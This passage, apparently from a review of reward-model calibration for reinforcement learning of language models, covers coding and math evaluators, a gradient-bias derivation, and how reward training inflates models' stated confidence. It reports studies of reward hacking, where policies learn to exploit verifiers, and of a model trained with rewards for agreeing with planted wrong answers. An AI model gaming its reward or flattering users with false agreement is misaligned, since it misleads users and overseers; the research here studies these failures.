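| 2 | Solved | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Failed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Failed | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| AUC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both evaluators pick attempt 1, so a developer who keeps only the top attempt can't tell them apart. Sound puts both solved attempts above both failed ones. Erratic gets only two of the four solved-failed pairs right, no better than chance. Its scores are also much further from the results, by 0.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.50. (Each score has its own ECE bin here, so the ECE figures are only illustrative.)

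Best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring attempt, whereas reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score. With Erratic as the reward, training makes attempt 3, which failed, more likely and attempt 2, which solved the task, less likely. Verifier B had this kind of problem on eight tasks with 32 attempts each, often giving low scores to solved attempts and high scores to failed ones.

### From calibration error to gradient bias

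Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for calibration. Let τ be an attempt, π(τ) the probability that the policy produces it, and c(τ) its result, 1 if solved and 0 if not. The gradient ∇log π(τ) is the change to the policy's parameters that makes τ more likely. The ideal update weights this change by the true result, and the actual update weights it by the evaluator's score r(τ):

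ideal update = E[c(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

actual update = E[r(τ) ∇log π(τ)]

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error in the update:

error = E[(r − c) ∇log π]

Now let m(r) be the share of attempts with score r that succeed. If 60 per cent of the attempts scored 0.9 are solved, m(0.9) is 0.6. Adding and subtracting m(r) splits the error in two:

error = E[(r − m(r)) ∇log π] + E[(m(r) − c) ∇log π]

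The term with r − m(r) is the bias from miscalibration. This bias varies with the score, so an evaluator that is overconfident at 0.9 and accurate at 0.3 gives too much weight to whatever is common among the attempts it scores at 0.9. ECE estimates the average absolute value of r − m(r).

The term with m(r) − c comes from solved and failed attempts that share a score. Shum and colleagues leave it out, and conclude that a calibrated reward causes no systematic bias. That doesn't follow. The constant forecast of 0.55 in the restaurant example was perfectly calibrated, but as a reward it would give the update

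E[0.55 ∇log π] = 0.55 × E[∇log π] = 0

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the policy can't make every attempt more likely at once, and the average of ∇log π over its attempts is zero. A reward that is the same for every attempt therefore teaches the policy nothing. Calibration removes one part of the error, and removing the rest requires discrimination, the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones.

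The paper also states, incorrectly, that miscalibration always increases the variance of the updates. Halving every score of a calibrated evaluator makes the scores miscalibrated but cuts the variance to a quarter.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The same identity shows that a high ECE need not cause any bias. If an evaluator overrates every attempt by 0.2, its ECE is 0.2, but the bias is 0.2 × E[∇log π], which is zero.

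In the actual training runs, the cancellation is exact for each group of attempts. Shum and colleagues used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that is more stable for this type of model. The policy made 16 attempts at each task, and the weight of each attempt in the update was

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *ViRA* (2026) prove that GRPO's normalization of scores within a group removes any offset or positive scale factor shared by the group. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) ranks unfinished coding attempts at the same task, and it likewise requires scores to be correct only up to a constant for each group.

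An error that depends on the score does not cancel. Two distorted versions of Sound show the difference. Halved multiplies each score by one half. Shifted divides the odds of success by 16, which is the error to expect from an evaluator that learned from one solved attempt for every eight failures and then scores attempts with two solved for every failure. Shifted's scores are 0.36, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.01. The table shows each attempt's weight in the update.

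| Attempt | Result | Sound | Halved | Shifted | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | +1.26 | +1.26 | +1.64 | +1.26 |
| 2 | Solved | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.02 | −1.26 |
| 3 | Failed | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.74 | +0.63 |
| 4 | Failed | −1.26 | −1.26 | −0.88 | −0.63 |
| ECE | | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Halved and Shifted have similar ECEs, and both rank all four attempts correctly. Halved trains the policy exactly as Sound does, but Shifted gives attempt 2 a slightly negative weight even though it solved the task. So calibration can matter even when the ranking is perfect, but the harm depends on the kind of error, which ECE doesn't measure.

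Research on pass-or-fail rewards has found something similar. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, whereas a policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on some feature of its answers. The second kind of error could explain verifier B's collapse, if the policy learned to produce the failed attempts that verifier B overrated.

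A direct test would distort verifier A's scores with an increasing function, which preserves its top picks and AUC, and then train a policy on the distorted scores. Shum and colleagues did not run this test.

### Comparisons between tasks

The paper's AUC is also a limited guide to group-based training, which compares only attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues computed the AUC by pooling 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so at most one in 500 of the pairs of one solved and one failed attempt can come from the same task.

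*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to pool attempts across tasks. On 80,036 coding attempts, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUC of 0.945. Within a task, its AUC was 0.500, because it gave every attempt the same score. For the same reason, it would produce no update if used as the reward in GRPO or GSPO.

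SWE-RM must do better than that within tasks, or it couldn't pick good attempts. How much better is unknown, because the paper doesn't report AUC within tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) measured it for another reward model, within each group that had both right and wrong answers. The median was 0.92 but the mean was only 0.79, so the model ranked some groups badly. Pooled ECE has the same weakness, because it includes errors in a task's average score, which group training would cancel.

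### What the training data changed

ECE fell from 0.481 with 500 training attempts to 0.067 with 100,000, though it rose from 0.158 to 0.232 between 2,000 and 5,000. Beyond 25,000 attempts, calibration kept improving, but evaluators got little better at picking the best attempt. Evaluators trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes picked worse as the number of candidates grew, because they can choose a single badly overrated failure over a successful attempt.

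The ratio of solved to failed attempts had a large effect on calibration. These results are for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Solved to failed in training | AUC | ECE | Top pick of 32 solves the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0 |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4 |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8 |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6 |

The 1:4 evaluator was best at picking attempts, even though its ECE was more than twice that of the 2:1 evaluator. Much of the calibration error probably comes from a wrong base rate. Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt, which matches the share of successful attempts in the 2:1 data. In the 1:8 data, only 11 per cent of attempts succeed, which is 56 points too low, and the 1:8 evaluator's ECE is close to that gap, at 54 points.

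If so, Platt scaling could easily remove most of this error, since changing the base rate shifts every score's log-odds by roughly the same amount. Without that correction, the error would distort the reward as the Shifted column shows. Verifier B was trained on 1:4 data, so a wrong base rate may have contributed to its failure. That can't be the whole explanation, because it was overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

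Mixing attempts from different models gave the highest AUC for both Qwen3-Coder models. It also gave the best picks for Flash but the worst for Max. Among task collections used alone, SWE-rebench gave the highest AUC and the best picks, and adding other collections sometimes improved calibration.

How much text the evaluator could read mattered more for picking the best attempt. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5 per cent of attempts, and its top picks solved 67.4 per cent of tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt, and its top picks solved 74.4 per cent.

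### Results on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. The next table shows how often the top pick of 32 attempts solved the problem, as of December 2025. SWE-Gym and DeepSWE are earlier systems. DeepSWE has one evaluator that runs tests and one that doesn't.

| Evaluator | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | Solved, Flash (%) | Solved, Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
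| None, single attempt | – | – | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE, without tests | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| DeepSWE, with tests | – | – | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

On Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's evaluator had nearly the same AUC as SWE-RM, but its picks were no better than a single attempt. A high pooled AUC therefore doesn't guarantee good selection. Part of the gap may come from SWE-Gym's 32,000-token limit.

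For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score, r, with the test result. The reward was 1 + r if the tests passed, r if they failed, and r − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. Because r lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can't score higher than one that passes. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps this guarantee but has the policy judge its own attempts, which avoids training a separate reward model.

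The scores matter most when all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, because the tests alone then give no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in such groups. If 15 attempts have the same reward and one has a lower reward, a formula in *ViRA* gives the lower one a weight of −3.87, however small the difference.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training, with one attempt per task. The paper doesn't report final SWE-bench Verified figures for two of the rewards.

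| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | – | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated evaluator | – | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward did best throughout, although its 3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 tasks and the paper reports no error margins. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on the other four benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it led to faster progress at first and a weaker final result. The poorly calibrated evaluator did far worse, but it was trained on only 5,000 attempts and also had a lower AUC, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either.

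These scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) put the best result at 80.9 per cent in February 2026 and recommended abandoning the benchmark, partly because leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent (about 82 tasks). Many of these had tests that reject correct solutions. SWE-RM's ECE on this benchmark therefore measures how well its scores predict the test results, and a well-calibrated evaluator would have to give low scores to correct solutions that the tests reject.

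## Mathematics: a calibrated probability of correctness as the reward

The coding experiments left open whether better calibration makes a better training reward, because the evaluators also differed in how well they told good attempts from bad. Mathematics allows a closer test because researchers can hide the answer key from the evaluator and still use it to check every score during training. Rudransh Agnihotri and Manasvi Kapoor did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Both work for FuturixAI, the company that built the evaluator they tested.

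### From a question to a reward

The evaluator, FxAI-DM, has 26 billion parameters. FuturixAI made it from the language model Qwen3.8-27B by adding a trained output layer, which converts the network's final internal state into a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question instead of generating text. The company trained the evaluator for general decision making, without reward-model data.

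To score an answer, Agnihotri and Kapoor show the evaluator the problem and the answer and ask whether the final answer is correct. They ask twice, listing "correct" first and then second, and average the two probabilities, which removes any bias towards one position. Platt scaling then turns the average p into the reward:

r = σ(1.036 × log(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556)

The slope is close to 1, so the correction mostly shifts scores down. A probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and 0.50 becomes 0.36.

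They fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and froze them before training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had collected these answers from four other language models for their benchmark, PPE. (The paper's abstract mentions "about a hundred labels", but that figure comes from separate tests on fixed data.)

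### Five results for one policy

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model. At each of 100 steps, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 MATH problems, and a variant of GRPO updated it. Four runs differed only in the reward:

- a coin toss
- a *softmax judge*, which used the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompt, averaging and calibration procedure, but took its probability from the tokens for the option letters
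- the calibrated reward from FxAI-DM
- the answer key, which gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

The coin toss is a necessary control for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training, since it could complete more than half of them when given only the first 60 per cent of each.

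| Reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Mean answer length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 837 |
| Coin toss | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 863 |
| Softmax judge | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 856 |
| Calibrated reward | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 1,049 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss made no clear difference here. The calibrated reward beat the coin toss by 4.00 points on MATH500 (95 per cent interval +2.05 to +6.05), so the improvement came from the information in the reward. On the hardest level of MATH500, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 51.7 per cent. Training with the calibrated reward also came within 0.10 points of training with the answer key, although the interval includes a deficit of up to 1.75 points. The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so differences on them are weak evidence.

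It is unclear which of the two judges trains a better policy. The calibrated reward led by 1.30 points, with an interval of −0.50 to +3.10, but halfway through training the softmax judge was ahead, 74.8 to 73.9. This interval reflects the variation between test problems. Each reward had only one training run, with one random seed, so a second run could change the order.

The experiment also didn't include a run with FxAI-DM's uncalibrated probabilities. It therefore can't show that calibration is the reason this evaluator can replace an answer key on ordinary MATH problems, only that it can. Because the slope is so close to 1, training the policy on the raw probabilities might have worked about as well.

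### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Calibration studies usually rely on a fixed set of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead compared the reward with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run.

| Measured during training | Calibrated reward | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Both judges scored answers to the same problems, but the answers were not identical because each judge scored the policy it was training. The difference in ECE is large, and neither judge had seen its policy's answers during calibration.

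Both judges underestimated the policy's true accuracy throughout training, the calibrated reward by 0.04 to 0.06 on average and the softmax judge by 0.09 to 0.13. If the policy had learned to exploit the calibrated reward, the average reward should have risen above the true accuracy, but the gap stayed flat.

However, a hundred steps is a short test. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics with several verifiers and found that higher verifier accuracy on fixed data did not prevent reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of those runs, the reward diverged from true correctness only near step 450. FxAI-DM may be safer than the verifiers that failed because it judges without written reasoning, and Huang and colleagues found that such verifiers were harder to fool.

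*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) followed an image generator for much longer, through five rounds of 2,000 steps. A frozen judge's agreement with outside raters fell sharply as the generator changed. Updating the judge on its own labels restored agreement only briefly, and the typical peak in agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Developers therefore need fresh labels from another source to keep a reward calibrated over a long run.

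The choice of models also made the judge's task easier, since a model of about 26 billion parameters judged one of 1.7 billion. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers and found that errors by weak solvers were easier to detect than errors by strong ones. A policy as strong as its judge would be a harder test.

### Groups with nothing to rank

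Halving the calibration error did not clearly improve the policy, and the way GRPO uses scores explains much of this. In 57 per cent of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is zero for such groups. A judge that outputs probabilities will give the eight answers slightly different scores, but these groups have no right answer to rank above a wrong one. A better judge can therefore rank right answers above wrong ones more accurately only in the other 43 per cent of groups.

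In those mixed groups, the calibrated reward did rank answers better. When only one of the eight answers was correct, it gave that answer the highest score 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for the softmax judge and 12.5 per cent for chance.

GRPO also cancels part of the calibration error when it subtracts the group's average. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and accuracy, so general underconfidence accounts for at least 0.04 of the calibrated reward's ECE of 0.074 and at least 0.09 of the softmax judge's 0.141. Whatever part of that underconfidence is common to a group doesn't affect training.

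The size of the differences within a group still matters, because the runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which would have magnified small differences. If eight correct answers score between 0.95 and 0.99, none of their weights under Dr. GRPO exceeds 0.04 in size. In a group with four correct answers at 0.9 and four wrong ones at 0.1, the weights are +0.4 and −0.4.

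### Where the probabilities failed

An answer key provides no signal when every attempt at a problem fails. The untrained policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems and succeeded in at most three on 1,758. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained three more policies for 50 steps on those 1,758 problems, two of them with partial credit for wrong answers.

For the partial credit, the evaluator answers a second question: which step contains the first error? Let q(k) be the probability that it is step k of n, and q(none) the probability that there is no error. Then

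progress = q(none) + Σ q(k) × (k − 1) / n

If a ten-step solution has a 0.1 probability of containing no error, a 0.6 probability that its first error is at step 7, and a 0.3 probability that its first error is at step 9, its progress is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.70.

To test whether the evaluator finds real errors, the researchers took 800 failed answers and had the untrained policy finish each one from just before and just after the flagged step. It succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time when it started before the step and 6.9 per cent when it started after. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1 and 9.7 per cent.

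The first policy trained on the answer key alone. The second never used the key and received a reward of r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress. The third received 1 if its answer matched the key and 0.5 × progress otherwise.

| Reward on hard problems | MATH500 (%) | Hardest level (%) | Training problems, last 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 44.8 | – |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 | 23.0 |
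| Calibrated reward and progress | 74.1 | 48.9 | 19.6 |
| Answer key and progress | 75.7 | 52.1 | 21.6 |

The policy trained without the answer key improved, but it did worse than the one trained with it. The 1.2-point gap on MATH500 could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −2.9 to +0.5, but the policy trained without the key was also less accurate on the training problems. Using progress alongside the answer key made no significant difference.

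The evaluator's probabilities were much too high on these problems. They averaged 0.28, but only 17 per cent of answers were correct, and its ECE was 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 65 per cent of the correct answers and 9 to 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, about four in ten of the accepted answers were wrong too.

The calibration data probably explain part of this. Frick and colleagues had generally dropped problems on which a model got fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of its answers right, and 36 per cent of the MATH answers used for the fit were correct. Probabilities fitted at that success rate will tend to be too high when 17 per cent of answers are correct and too low when most are. The evaluator's errors on hard problems and on the full training set follow this pattern.

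Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers without an answer key accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but did not become consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Shifting every score by the same amount cannot correct this, because the share of correct answers the verifiers miss changes with difficulty.

The narrow gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is a more likely cause of the weaker policy than overconfidence, which is Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation, because an overestimate shared by a whole group cancels out. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward if the reward barely separates the answers the policy is likely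 to give. The partial credit also narrowed the gap, supplying about half of the 0.41 by a rough calculation from the reported averages.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That should help a developer who applies a threshold, but it may not help training, because it can narrow the gaps between scores. A drop in the success rate from 36 to 17 per cent lowers the log-odds by about 1. The same shift would turn scores of 0.60 and 0.20 into 0.36 and 0.08, reducing the gap from 0.40 to 0.27.

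### Transfer to other subjects

The researchers also applied the calibration fitted on MATH to four other collections in PPE, each with 1,024 answers. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MBPP+ has programming tasks. The table gives the ECE before and after applying the fit.

| Collection | FxAI-DM, raw | FxAI-DM, MATH fit | Softmax judge, raw | Softmax judge, MATH fit |
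|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit improved FxAI-DM's calibration on all four new collections and worsened the softmax judge's on all four. Code remained FxAI-DM's weakest subject. Of the programs it scored above 0.9 before calibration, 74 per cent were correct, compared with 87 to 94 per cent of answers scored that high on MATH, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

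Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model reading code without running it cannot detect the edge case that makes a program fail a hidden test. This explains why the evaluator can't perfectly separate good programs from bad ones, but not why it is overconfident, since an evaluator that misses such bugs could still learn to output 0.74. SWE-RM, which also reads code without running it, had a much lower ECE after training on test results from the same kind of task.

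### Probabilities against preference scores

The last comparison is with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a series trained on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss. Agnihotri and Kapoor put the model's raw scores on PPE through the logistic function and got an average probability of correctness of 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47. This error is expected because the loss leaves the level of the scores undetermined.

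They then gave every evaluator the same 100 labels for calibration. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better), which are best compared within a row.

| Benchmark | Skywork | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.217 | 0.184 | 0.222 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.297 | 0.373 |
| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.214 | 0.215 |

Calibration corrected most of the error in the scale of the Skywork model's scores on PPE, reducing its ECE from 0.455 to 0.073, but it could not make the scores more informative. Always predicting the base rate of 0.47 would give a Brier score of about 0.249. The Skywork model improves on that by 0.032 and FxAI-DM by 0.065.

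PPE tests how well a model judges whether a single answer is correct, and it pools answers to different problems. That puts a preference-trained model at a disadvantage, since its scores need not be comparable between problems. Even so, the Skywork model separated right answers from wrong ones better than FxAI-DM on code and GPQA.

The Skywork model clearly wins on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the better answer to one prompt. Both benchmarks test more than taste. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether evaluators notice subtle differences in content and resist differences in style. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists mathematics and factual accuracy among RewardBench 2's subjects, and most cases have one good answer and three rejected ones. The Skywork model's training closely matches this task, but a matching format isn't enough for it to win, because FxAI-DM wins on JudgeBench,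 which also compares answers to the same prompt.

These results support using preference training to pick the best of several answers, and training a model to predict the probability of correctness when the task is to decide whether to accept a single answer. But the Skywork model and FxAI-DM also differ in size and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training target contributes.

The softmax judge is a closer control for FxAI-DM because both start from the same language model. When the researchers trained a new output layer on the original Qwen model with 1,600 labels, its Brier score on PPE improved from 0.217 to 0.198. A new layer on FxAI-DM reached 0.177, so FuturixAI's training had improved the model's internal state as well as how its output is computed from that state.

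Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide independent evidence that token probabilities can miss information in a model's internal state. They kept a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal state to predict whether a science answer met a given criterion. The classifier's F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts was 0.835, compared with 0.449 for the same model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Using the classifier as the reward in GRPO raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594, and computing the rewards took 10.7 times as long.

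Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with the Skywork model. The model might still work as a reward for mathematics despite its poor probabilities on PPE, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which is what preference training prepares a model for.

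## How reward training makes the trained model overconfident

Calibration matters for the trained policy as well as for the evaluator. A chatbot that answers a medical question may add that it is 90 per cent sure, and users may act on that number. Researchers measure a policy's confidence in two main ways, which can give different results. They calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer (token-probability confidence), or they ask the model how sure it is (stated confidence).

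### Before and after post-training

*Post-training* covers everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning and training on example answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. GPT-4, from 2023, is the best-known early case of this effect.

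Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open models before and after post-training on about 22,000 factual questions, measuring confidence by token probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.042 to 0.400, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95 per cent confidence rose from 50 to 1,768. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points, so most of the rise in ECE came from higher confidence.

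The researchers attribute the overconfidence more to the changed weights than to the chat format, but the evidence from their own test is less clear. Removing the chat format left 53 per cent of Mistral-7B's confident errors, 41 per cent of Qwen3-8B's and only 17 per cent of a Llama model's. Even without the format, each model made at least four times as many confident errors as it did before reward training.

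Post-training combines several procedures, so comparing a model before and after it can't show which one causes the overconfidence. A more direct test is whether reward models score confident-sounding answers higher.

### Higher scores for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a line stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), that was unrelated to the answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each of three evaluators gave the first item the higher score.

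| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer against worse, no confidence stated | 92 | 83 | 75 |
| Better answer with high confidence against the same answer with low | 97 | 97 | 60 |
| Worse answer with high confidence against the same answer with low | 87 | 94 | 59 |
| Worse answer with high confidence against better answer with low | 59 | 52 | 36 |

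ArmoRM picked the worse answer in 8 per cent of the original pairs, but in 59 per cent when the worse answer expressed high confidence and the better one expressed low confidence. ArmoRM learned its component scores from ratings, so the bias towards confident answers isn't limited to training on comparisons.

Reward models can also penalise doubt expressed in ordinary words. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. All five scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

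The bias may come from human preferences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores, which suggests that the people who supplied the preference data disliked hedging. That work also found that plain statements scored above emphatic ones, so stronger wording doesn't always raise the score.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without retraining the models. They averaged a reward model's internal states separately for hedged and direct answers, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed the part of each new internal state that lay along it. Afterwards, the models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. The reward models evidently contained some information about their own reliability,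 which the bias had hidden.

### Two repairs to the reward

A policy trained on a biased reward should learn to claim high confidence. Leng and colleagues tested two publicly available models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, and found that both mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while their predecessors used a wider range. They also trained models themselves to compare ordinary PPO with two methods meant to reduce overconfidence.

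*PPO-M* changes the reward model. The researchers attach a high and a low confidence to each answer and fine-tune the reward model with two losses:

Preferred answer: −log σ(r(answer, high) − r(answer, low))

Rejected answer: −log σ(r(answer, low) − r(answer, high))

Each loss compares an answer with itself, so anything in the score that depends only on the prompt and the answer cancels out. The losses therefore can't train a reward model to score good answers above bad ones, and the method has to start from a reward model that already does.

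*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r̂, and adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

reward = r̂ + 2 (r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here m is a running average of recent scores. If m is 1, an answer scoring 3 earns 5 with full confidence, and an answer scoring −1 earns −3. With no confidence, either answer earns 1.

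Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C rewards a model for stating a confidence of 0.7 when its answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best report is always 1 for an answer that scores above the average and 0 for one that scores below it. The PPO-M losses favour high confidence for any answer that is more likely than not to be the preferred one, even though a preferred answer can still be wrong. PPO-C also compares scores from different prompts with one average, although preference training doesn't determine the level of the scores for each prompt.

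The next table shows results for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters when it reasons in writing before answering. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions. AUC is calculated from the model's stated confidence. The third row is a control in which the model is asked to state its confidence during training, but the reward model is still the biased one.

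| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 54.8 | 0.437 | 0.51 | 71.0 | 0.193 | 0.62 |
| PPO | 73.9 | 0.257 | 0.52 | 73.6 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| PPO, asking for confidence | 74.3 | 0.255 | 0.50 | 71.9 | 0.265 | 0.56 |
| PPO-M | 77.0 | 0.191 | 0.55 | 73.5 | 0.156 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 76.4 | 0.155 | 0.56 | 71.9 | 0.117 | 0.60 |

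The paper says that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but ECE rose in only 11 of its 24 comparisons across two models, six datasets and two ways of prompting. One reason is that a model that always states 100 per cent confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. After PPO, Llama-3 got 26.1 per cent of the GSM8K problems wrong and had an ECE of 0.257. Its ECE had improved because it solved more problems, but its stated confidence was still almost useless.

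The control is better evidence that the biased reward causes overconfidence. For Llama-3, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 9 of 12 comparisons when the policy had to state its confidence during training, compared with 3 of 12 with ordinary PPO.

PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M did in 23, and neither repair had much effect on general chat ability. But on GSM8K the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 or 0.56. The models had mostly become less confident overall. Adding the PPO-M losses to DPO helped a Mistral model more, raising its AUC on GSM8K from 0.53 to 0.72 and lowering its ECE from 0.42 to 0.19.

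### Training a model to agree with errors

A reward can also encourage *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration on other questions. It compared three copies of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training, the second was trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and the third was trained for 750 steps with GRPO. The GRPO reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words expressing certainty.

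All three models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Sahoo measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four option letters. He tried to correct the calibration with *matrix scaling*, which extends Platt scaling to several options and can change which option has the highest probability. He fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on the other 800.

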